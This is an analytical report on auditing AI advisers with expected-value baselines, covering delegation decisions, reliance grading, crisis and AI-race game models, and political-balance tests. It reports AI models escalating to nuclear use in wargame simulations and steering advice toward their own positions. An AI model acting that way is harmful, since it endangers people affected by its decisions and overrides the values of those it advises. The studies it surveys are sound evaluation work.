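Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed real data from an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little compared with following it on the wrong questions. The estimate probably exaggerates the harm from following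 it on the wrong questions, because almost every case was unique and the main calculation in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the answers. A coarser calculation, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues point out that if neither the human nor the AI knows anything about the answer, every reliance level from 0% to 100% gives the same payoff. The same is true if both are excellent and equally good. In these cases there is no single b, and an auditor who picks 50% because it looks fair will find faults that don't affect the payoff.

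Expressing a loss as a percentage of the possible gain can also mislead when that gain is small. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that choosing case by case hardly improved on always following it. Dividing by such a small gain makes a trivial loss look serious. Auditors should therefore also report the loss in money, and set their tolerance in money where they can.

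The framework allows only two choices, while a good adviser might recommend that software assess the claims and people check some of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost per action when an AI agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how much unreviewed errors cause further errors. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. If errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed can lie in between. In the book's examples, that share is 78% when h is about a third of c, 8% when h is four-fifths of c, and zero when h exceeds c. An auditor who checks only whether the adviser recommended "AI" would treat the 78% and 8% policies as the same advice.

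### Sound advice that turns out badly

An office that follows good advice about delegating will still see the software make mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance on AI. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted the AI's recommendation when it was correct and rejected it when it was wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever they could expect to do better, the AI or their own judgment.

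Fok and Weld argue for grading a decision by its strategy rather than its outcome. They point out that seeing the best doctor in the world was not a mistake just because the treatment failed. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI recommendations, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would make following the AI right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart in advance.

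Judging delegation advice by outcome rather than expected value makes a large difference. Suppose software gets 10% of claims wrong, staff get 14% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 8.6% of claims (0.10 × 0.86), the software will be wrong where staff would have been right. An auditor grading by outcome would therefore mark the advice as bad in 86 of every thousand claims, even though the recommendation to delegate was correct in all of them.

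Many researchers nevertheless grade by outcome. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the usual measures depend on whether the AI's advice was correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose defining overreliance as relying on a model and not achieving the desired outcome. Their reason is that career or relationship advice may have no correct answer to check, but one can still find out later how the person is doing. Outcomes are therefore useful evidence about a policy over many people, but a single bad outcome isn't evidence of bad advice.

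An auditor needs outcomes to check the probabilities. If the software was expected to err in 10% of claims and errs in 130 of the first 1,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. At a 13% error rate, its expected loss is 195, and advice to keep using it is now wrong, though the original advice may have been sound.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that grading by strategy leaves open what information should be used to calculate the expected value. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for using the information the decision-maker had at the time. But a chatbot can ask for more information. If a manager gives no error rates and the chatbot recommends automation without asking for any, the auditor can reasonably fault it for not asking, even if the software turns out to be excellent.

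### Testing models against known payoffs

Some tests need no probabilities, because one option is better whatever happens. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point. In the condition with the largest penalty, waiting for the expert took 1.5 points off the score, so a model that consulted could score at most −0.5, while a model that answered alone would score 0 or 1. The baseline rate for consulting is therefore 0%. The models consulted in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

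Consulting was a clear fault under those rules, and difficulty with arithmetic may partly explain it. When You et al. gave the models the accuracy and cost figures in a separate numerical task, they chose the higher-scoring action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When the models were given both expected scores, they chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. An auditor could run the same check by giving an adviser the figures for the claims office, then the totals of 150 and 160. If the advice improves only with the totals, the adviser probably has trouble with the calculation. If it stays the same, the adviser may be giving weight to something the payoffs leave out.

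These experiments test whether a model hands over its own work, and it may behave differently when a manager asks about someone else's work. They still suggest a useful audit case where the software makes fewer errors, its errors are no more harmful, and it saves labour. Advice to keep the staff would then need a reason other than the stated payoffs.

### What the payoffs leave out

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the skills and motivation to do it themselves, and that organisations may weaken their own oversight. Assessors who no longer handle ordinary claims, for example, may get worse at difficult ones. A calculation that includes only errors and wages leaves out these losses, as well as the trouble with appeals that panellists may raise. In the claims example, any omitted cost above 10 per claim reverses the advice.

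The calculation can include estimates of some of these costs. An office could price lost skill by what it would spend on training or on keeping a few assessors in practice. Accountability is harder to price, because some people believe that a policyholder is entitled to a human decision no matter how much the software saves. An arbitrary price would only hide that disagreement, so the auditor should treat human review as a requirement, remove the cases it covers and calculate b from the rest.

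The difficulty of taking a task back is easier to account for if the calculation covers more than one year. Suppose each software error will cost either 1,400 or 1,700, with equal probability, and the office will learn which in a year. The software's average loss per claim is 155, so delegating looks better than keeping staff at 160. But if the office dismisses its assessors now and cannot rehire them, it must keep using the software even if errors cost 1,700. If it waits a year, it can automate at 140 per claim if errors cost 1,400 and keep its staff at 160 if they cost 1,700, an average of 150. Waiting costs 5 more per claim in the first year and saves 5 in each later year, so it costs less overall if the office is planning for more than two years.

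Some engineers use a blunter rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents get human approval before any irreversible action, however confident they are. By the expected-value benchmark, this is too cautious when a mistake would do little harm and the agent is nearly always right. But the rule protects against harms that nobody thought to include in the calculation, so an auditor should hesitate before calling an adviser biased for following it.

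Effects on third parties raise a different problem, because the principal may not want to count them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of an undetected AI error equal to the business the company would lose when customers leave. That figure is sensible for the company, but someone harmed by a post the AI wrongly allowed may not be a customer.

Suppose each software error costs policyholders a further 700, and each human error costs them 300 because staff correct mistakes sooner. The software's expected loss rises to 220 and the staff's to 202, so delegation is the worse choice. The insurer's manager asked what was good for the office, and the adviser was still right by that standard. An auditor working for a regulator would probably want the second calculation. Publishing both calculations is better than choosing one without saying so, because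 the verdict depends on whose losses count. Payoffs that depend on a rival's response need a different calculation.

### Error rates that nobody can trust

The benchmark is reliable only if its probabilities are accurate. A vendor may have measured its software's error rate on easy claims, and the office may never have measured its own. Even a fair test can be too small. If software gets 50 of 500 test claims wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%, so its expected loss could be anywhere between 111 and 189, a range that easily includes the staff's 160. To distinguish a 10% error rate from the break-even rate of 10.7% with the same confidence, the vendor would need to test nearly 8,000 claims.

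Asking the AI how likely it is to succeed does not give a reliable estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks, and every model overestimated its chances. In another test, it offered models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their decisions to accept were roughly rational given their own estimates, but often poor because those estimates were too high. The newest models in the study were from 2025, and the Claude models were becoming less overconfident with each generation, so current models may do better.

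If the auditor calculates b from the model's own estimates of success, an overconfident adviser that recommends itself shows no excess recommendations of AI, but if the auditor uses measured success rates, the same adviser recommends AI too often. Measured rates are better for judging whether the advice serves the principal. The model's own estimates help distinguish overconfidence from a preference for AI, which a developer would correct differently.

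### Reporting the range

When payoffs and probabilities are uncertain, the auditor can report how far each one could move before the advice changed. In the claims example, changing one figure at a time gives these limits:

| Figure | Value used | Delegation pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a software error | 1,500 | below 1,600 |
| Software error rate | 10% | below 10.7% |
| Cost of a human error | 1,000 | above 929 |
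| Human error rate | 14% | above 13% |
| Labour per claim | 20 | above 10 |
| Omitted costs of delegation, per claim | 0 | below 10 |

Medical researchers call this threshold analysis. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, applied it to a comparison of weight-loss diets in which low-fat diets came out best. For six of the ten comparisons between types of diet, an error of 5 kg in either direction would not have changed the recommendation. For three others, an error of about 1 kg would have switched it to low-carbohydrate diets. Standard ratings of evidence quality did not show which comparisons mattered to the recommendation. An auditor can likewise ignore an uncertain figure that is far from its threshold and concentrate on figures that are close to theirs.

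Changing one figure at a time can make advice look safer than it is. A software error cost of 1,550 and a labour cost of 15 are each within their limits, but together they bring both expected losses to 155, so the advantage disappears. Auditors should also test changes that are likely to occur together.

Changing the payoffs can change whether a person is worth consulting, even if the person and the AI are as skilled as before. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, paired an AI that reads chest X-rays with five radiologists on five conditions. They changed only the rewards for correct decisions, keeping the images, the AI and the radiologists' readings the same. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling it out earned the same reward, consulting the radiologist had some estimated value in all 25 radiologist-condition pairings. When correctly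 ruling it out earned five times as much, consulting had value in only 7. The radiologists still knew things that the AI did not, but their knowledge rarely changed the best decision. Similarly, a loss adjuster's ability to tell an old leak from a stain justifies keeping the adjuster on a claim only if it would change what the insurer pays often enough to cover the cost.

Small changes in payoffs can also change b a lot. Among the 100 offices, 25 would lose 1 per claim by automating. If software became 2 cheaper per claim everywhere, it would be the better choice in those offices too, and b would rise from 45% to 70%. The adviser's excess would then fall from 25 points to zero without any change in its advice. Reporting only one of these figures makes the result look more certain than it is, so an auditor should report the excess at both ends of the plausible range, along with the money lost.

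The range needs justification. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends judging medical predictions only over the decision thresholds that matter in practice, such as 5% to 20%, instead of over every possible threshold. If an auditor lets the cost of a software error vary from zero to a million, almost any advice will be optimal at some cost in that range, and no adviser can fail. A very narrow range brings back the false precision. The principal is usually the best person to set the range for costs, and should do so before anyone has seen the adviser's answers. For the claims office, a range of 1,200 to 1,550 would support delegation throughout, if the other figures hold. A range of 1,400 to 1,800 would not settle whether to delegate, so the auditor should accept either recommendation but check whether the adviser told the manager that the answer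 depends on what a software error costs.

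## Expected value in rivalries: when escalating or racing pays

An expected-value benchmark for escalation advice needs a probability for each response the rival might make. If a ministry is deciding what to do about a rammed patrol boat, for example, the rival government will watch what it does and then respond. By contrast, the error rate of claims software doesn't depend on whether an office adopts it. The auditor must also decide whose payoff to maximise, because both sides may end up worse off if each makes the move that is best for itself.

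### When restraint pays

Suppose two governments each decide once, at the same time, whether to restrain or escalate. The table gives one side's payoffs in three standard games, and the other side faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| This side escalates alone | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both escalate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
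| This side restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the ministry does better by escalating, whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival escalates. An auditor who wants to maximise the ministry's payoff would therefore set b at 100% escalation. But if both governments follow that advice, each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. The two payoffs add up to 8 if both hold back, 5 if one escalates and 2 if both do, so an auditor who wants to maximise the total would set b at 0%. An adviser that recommends escalation in 30% of such crises is 70 percentage points too cautious if b is based on the ministry's payoff, and 30 points too aggressive if b is based on the total.

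Advice can pass the individual benchmark even though it harms both governments if both receive it. The joint benchmark requires the ministry to show restraint even when the rival is certain to escalate, because the combined payoff is then 5 instead of 2. The rival gets all 5, so the ministry could fairly question whether the adviser was serving its interests.

The two benchmarks move closer together if crises recur. Suppose each side holds back until the other escalates, then escalates in every later crisis. Escalating first gains a side 1 now but loses it 3 in each later crisis, so restraint is the better choice if each crisis has more than a 25% chance of being followed by another. Restraint is better only because each side would retaliate. An adviser that never recommended escalation would remove the rival's reason to hold back, which supports Admiral Richard's point about deterrence.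 Under this rule, b is 0% before a provocation and 100% after one, so the auditor should score the two kinds of case separately. The rule is also too harsh for real use, because one accidental ramming would start permanent hostility.

The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in one number. Escalating alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because seizing disputed waters brings sanctions. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are:

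restrain: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q

escalate: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Restraint is better when 4q is greater than 1 + 2q, that is, when q is above 0.5. If q is 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and escalation 2.2. If q is 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and escalation 1.8. Two auditors who agree on every payoff but differ modestly about the rival could therefore set b differently, one at 0% and the other at 100%.

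Watching what rivals do may not settle the disagreement, because the advice can produce the behavior being observed. If both governments use advisers that put q at 0.4, both escalate and the advisers' pessimism looks justified. If the advisers put q at 0.6, both governments restrain and the optimism looks justified. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests comparing AI models' choices with calculated equilibria. That gives a single b in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game an adviser could match an equilibrium by always recommending restraint or always recommending escalation.

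Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. It fits a crisis in which mutual escalation could end in nuclear war, the worst outcome for both sides. Restraint has an expected value of 1 + 3q and escalation 5q, so restraint is better when q is *below* one half. A rival that looks determined to fight is therefore a reason to hold back in chicken, though it is a reason to escalate in the assurance game. An auditor who picks the wrong game can fault sound advice even with a perfect estimate of q.

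### Racing to build AI

Governments and companies face a similar choice when they race to develop a technology. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

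Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it a payoff just under 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows what happens if the leader's adviser recommends a higher level.

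| Leader's safety level | Rival's best reply | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Let the leader win | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | Overtake with just under 0.4 | about 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Overtake with just under 0.7 | about 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1, if both agree to it | (keeps the agreement) | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

By the individual benchmark, the leader should choose 0.6. Slightly more caution leaves the leader worse off and raises the risk of disaster, because a less careful team wins. An auditor who assumes that slower is always safer would reward advice to be slightly more cautious. Full safety by the leader alone reduces the risk but lowers the leader's expected value by 0.25. An agreement is better for both teams than the race, but the rival could gain by breaking it (0.70 against 0.50), so it would need a way to check compliance.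 If the response scale contains only "race" and "slow down", the auditor cannot credit an adviser for recommending that the leader seek such an agreement.

The payoffs in the table are the teams' own. People outside the race bear the risk of disaster without any chance of winning, so a regulator might judge the advice by the risk column alone.

According to *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of each other's capabilities. In its model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster, and a leader ahead by only 0.1 accepts a 90% risk. Real officials may not accept that much risk, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

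Even a very large potential catastrophe might not deter every player. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hits all players equally and appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that comparison. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues also assume a disaster that affects all teams equally. But in their model the winner's own safety level determines the risk, so the loss does not cancel out. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the principal's restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it.

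Whether racing pays also depends on how much a firm values future profits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a game in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop. Once the technology is ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Under some conditions, racing at full speed forever is the only equilibrium. Faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and more weight on future profits each favour going slower, and the threat of racing later can give both firms a reason to slow down now. Advice to race may therefore be right for an impatient firm but wrong for a patient one with the same technology.

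Scoring one decision at a time would miss this. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier AI models play companies in a race that lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development pays more in every round, whatever the rival does, but each unsafe choice raises the risk of a setback that can strike the winner at the end. Judging by each round's payoff would set b at 100% unsafe and count every safe choice as an error, even though the best number of unsafe choices over the whole race depends on how large the final risk is. The models followed more extreme policies than human players, who varied more, but that alone does not make the models' policies worse.

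### What models did in simulated crises

Most evidence on AI and escalation comes from simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, using models that are now long out of date. In each run, one model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each of the five models played each of three scenarios ten times. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and totalled the scores for each nation.

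In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4 never chose violence, while nearly 3% of the actions of Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model, were violent, including a few nuclear strikes. But GPT-4's average escalation score was 9.8 and Llama's was 4.4, because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions and its many milder provocations outweighed Llama's few attacks. Which model leans more toward escalation depends on whether the auditor adds up scores or counts attacks, and neither method shows whether an action was the nation's best move.

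*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports much higher rates. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

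The rules rewarded this behaviour. Each turn, territory generally went to whichever side had escalated further, and a big enough lead ended the game. GPT-5.2 was far more restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models, so its restraint was a mistake under the game's payoffs. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, using nuclear weapons in every one.

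The contest for territory was also zero-sum, so the two sides' payoffs have the same total whatever happens, and the joint benchmark cannot favour restraint. The simulation weakened both sides' forces after nuclear strikes, but territory normally decided the winner. A real nuclear exchange could leave both countries far worse off, so the escalation rate that wins this game is a poor baseline for advice to a ministry.

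The games do show how often a rival backs down, which is one figure the benchmark needs. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats and demonstrations as well as strikes. This is a reason to doubt any ministry's plan that depends on a nuclear threat working more often than that. But the opponents were AI models, and human leaders might respond differently.

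The calculation should also include accidents. In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three rungs further up the ladder than the player intended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice this way without ever choosing it. An auditor should count the move a model chose when measuring r, but include the chance of an accident when working out which move was best.

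An earlier experiment, reported in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), found hardly any escalation. Payne told five models that they led a country in a dispute over islands, a border or a trade route. They could negotiate for a guaranteed half point of control, match the rival's actions for a 50% chance of one point, or escalate for a 25% chance of two points. The models chose "escalate" once in over 700 decisions, and 12 more times in a French version of the border dispute.

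Every option was worth half a point on average, so if only control matters, there is no single b. If casualties count too, negotiation is best in the military disputes and b is zero there. But in the island dispute, even "match" meant sending warships to challenge the rival, which many people would call escalation. Counting "match" as escalation in all three English scenarios raises r from 0.1% to 43%.

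The wording also affected the choices. In the island dispute, the models chose "match" 75% of the time when the text stressed what the country might lose and 45% when it stressed what it might gain. The payoffs were identical, so expected value does not explain the difference.

### Training text or game objectives

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and deterrence than about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat to avoid one. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if rivals believe them. The doubts officials express in private probably don't reach the training data.

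League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the objectives games give players can lead them to escalate. They had AI models play a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and ran each of three versions a few times. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

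A few runs cannot establish the cause. The players in these games also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference explains why their first two versions stayed calmer than his games. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying both the objectives and the way players choose moves.

The existing results suggest that neither explanation is enough alone. Claude Sonnet 4, which took part in both of Payne's studies, chose "escalate" at most once in the English scenarios of 2025 but used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games in 2026. The training text was the same, so the set-up probably accounts for much of the difference. But models also behaved differently within the same set-up. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond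 hinting at nuclear use. Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities in the same scenario.

Rivera and colleagues had also tried removing the nations' goals. GPT-3.5 then took severe actions less often, but the rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not change significantly. Those two models had rarely taken severe actions even with the goals, so a drop would have been hard to detect.

If training text is the main cause of a model's lean, that lean is likely to carry over from a simulated crisis to a ministry's question. Experts who learned from the same books may share it. Training text could also distort the model's view of the rival. A model that takes public threats at face value will underestimate q, which makes escalation look better in the assurance game and worse in chicken. The auditor should therefore estimate q from what the rival did in earlier crises, not from its public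 statements or the model's own forecast.

If objectives are the main cause, the escalation rate depends on what the game's designer asked for. Force may have been a sensible way for Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, so b could be high when calculated for that objective. A ministry that mainly wants to protect its sailors and avoid a war needs a different b. The auditor should write the ministry's aims into each case in order of priority, as in the Taiwan Strait wargame, and calculate b from those aims. Running the same cases with no stated aims would show how far the model escalates by default.

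### Players are not advisers

In all these simulations, the models played leaders or governments instead of advising them. Rivera and colleagues think AI is more likely, for now, to advise officials than to have authority to act. They also warn that officials may come to carry out an AI's proposals with little thought, which would make the distinction matter less. Even so, Payne's 95% figure is for moves in a game, and the same models might recommend nuclear weapons far less often to a minister who asked for advice.

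An auditor could test whether the role affects r by giving a model the same crisis twice, once as the head of government and once as an adviser to that person. If the aims and payoffs were unchanged, b would be too, so a consistent difference in r would come from the role.

An adviser can also give answers that most of these games did not allow. It can ask how the rival behaved after the last incident, or say that its recommendation depends on whether the foreign captain acted under orders. It might recommend protesting now and sending a destroyer only if there is a second ramming. That last answer combines a protest with a threat, so the auditor can't count it as simply restraint or escalation. The auditor has to evaluate the whole plan, including how the rival is likely to respond to each step.

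## Balanced presentation: setting out the options evenly

To work out the best reply to a ramming, an auditor needs to know how much danger the ministry would accept for its sailors to keep control of a stretch of sea. Two governments could agree on every fact and probability and still choose differently, without either being mistaken, because one cares more about its crews and the other about its fishing grounds. If an AI adviser tells both to send a destroyer, it overrides the values of at least one of them.

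Balanced presentation avoids this because the adviser endorses no option and leaves the choice to the principal, who has the authority to make it and must live with the result.

Medicine has a well-developed version of this approach in patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that help patients choose between treatments. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration sets criteria for them. Its *IPDAS Second Round* describes the aids as tools for cases with more than one medically reasonable option, where each option has good and bad features that patients value differently. The case for leaving such choices to the principal is even stronger for AI, because one chatbot's preference reaches everyone who asks it.

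"Balance" can mean equal care for each option within an answer, equal quality when arguing either side, or the absence of a verdict. An adviser can be balanced in one sense but not another. Suppose a chatbot gives the claims manager four careful paragraphs on software and four on keeping the staff, then recommends software in the last line. It has treated the options with equal care but has still delivered a verdict. The answer also doesn't show whether the chatbot could write an equally good memo for each side.

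### Equal care for each option

Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles and found that only 12 defined balance. They combined those definitions, describing balance as a complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options, in content and format, that lets people process the information without bias. "Complete" means covering every relevant option, with its risks, benefits and uncertainties. "Unbiased" means giving good and bad news equal weight and passing no judgement on it. Format matters because a manager may react differently to being told that software gets 10% of claims wrong than to being told that it gets 90% right. Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, revised the definition to require a presentation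 that "does not favor one option over another".

An auditor can score this test with a checklist. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) describes a 47-item instrument that raters score on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The IPDAS criteria include showing good and bad features in equal detail, down to the fonts, the order and the display of statistics. But nearly every aid may pass the criterion on balance. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026) reports that 96% of 51 aids met it, although only 47% met all seven essential criteria. The standards have since changed. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 202 participants from 26 countries agreed on ten criteria as necessary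 to reduce biased decisions, besides seven that define a decision aid and 54 that might improve one.

The other method is to ask readers. Abhyankar's team found ten studies in which at least ten patients rated an aid's balance, usually on a five-point scale. The share who called their aid completely balanced ranged from 70% to 96% for aids that set the options side by side, and from 16% to 57% for the rest. These ratings are impressions, though, and a two-column table can look balanced even if it leaves out how often the software fails.

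For AI, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 political prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An OpenAI model grades each answer for five faults. Asymmetric coverage is the closest to the IPDAS criteria. It means stressing one perspective when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a single side. The other faults are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing to answer without good reason.

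The overall score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. At worst, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than these older models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so an auditor should take the baseline, b, from those answers. If they scored 0.04, for example, a model that scored 0.10 would have an excess of 0.06.

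### Equal quality for either side

An auditor can also ask the adviser to argue each side and compare the answers. For the claims office, the auditor would use separate prompts to ask for the best case for automating and the best case for keeping the staff. The test needs no panel or payoffs because each answer is the baseline for the other.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of balanced presentation that used 1,350 pairs of political prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately scored refusals and how often responses acknowledged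 opposing arguments.

Because Claude was grading Claude's responses, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But both graders could still be too lenient when they agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

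The rubric also determines how many models pass. Anthropic says that models would rarely pass if "although" had to appear at the same point in both responses, and that a test of length alone would miss persuasive wording.

### No verdict

*Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology* quotes the IPDAS definition of decision aids, which says they "do not advise people to choose one option over another". Under this standard, a grader records whether each answer recommends an option. The baseline rate is 0% for every option, so any recommendation counts as excess. The auditor has to count recommendations in both directions, because an adviser that always urged restraint would never escalate but would still fail every case.

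OpenAI's grading covers part of this test because it penalises political opinions that a model presents as its own. An adviser might avoid that penalty by writing that most naval analysts would send the destroyer, but the ministry would still get much the same advice.

The no-verdict test is also stricter than Anthropic's stated aim for Claude, which is to avoid *unsolicited* political opinions. The test rules out a verdict even when a ministry asks what to do, which is a request for an opinion.

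### From arguing a side to giving advice

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested whether models that can argue either side also give even-handed advice. They used 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

The researchers first made each of six models choose a side, six times per question. They counted the side a model usually chose as its position, though this may not be anything like a belief. They then tried three kinds of prompt in fresh conversations, three times for each side. In the advocacy prompts, the user asked for the strongest argument for one side. In the hypothetical prompts, the user said someone had asked them the question, mentioned a leaning and added, "Help me think this through." The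 advice prompts ended the same way, but the user was the one facing the decision.

Two AI judges scored each response from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score favours the model's own position. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans toward that position and s₂ the score when the user leans away from it. Then:

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2

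An adviser that insists on its own side scores +4 with both users, which gives an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. An adviser that agrees with everyone scores +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. For an adviser that favours neither side, both influences are 0.

When users asked for an argument, all six models argued for the requested side at nearly full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. With the hypothetical prompts, every model moved toward its own position in all five groups of questions. The table gives the results for public policy, where the models pushed their own positions least. Adding or subtracting the two influence scores gives the average reply to each kind of user.

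| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Reply if user shares model's position | Reply if user opposes it | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
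| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

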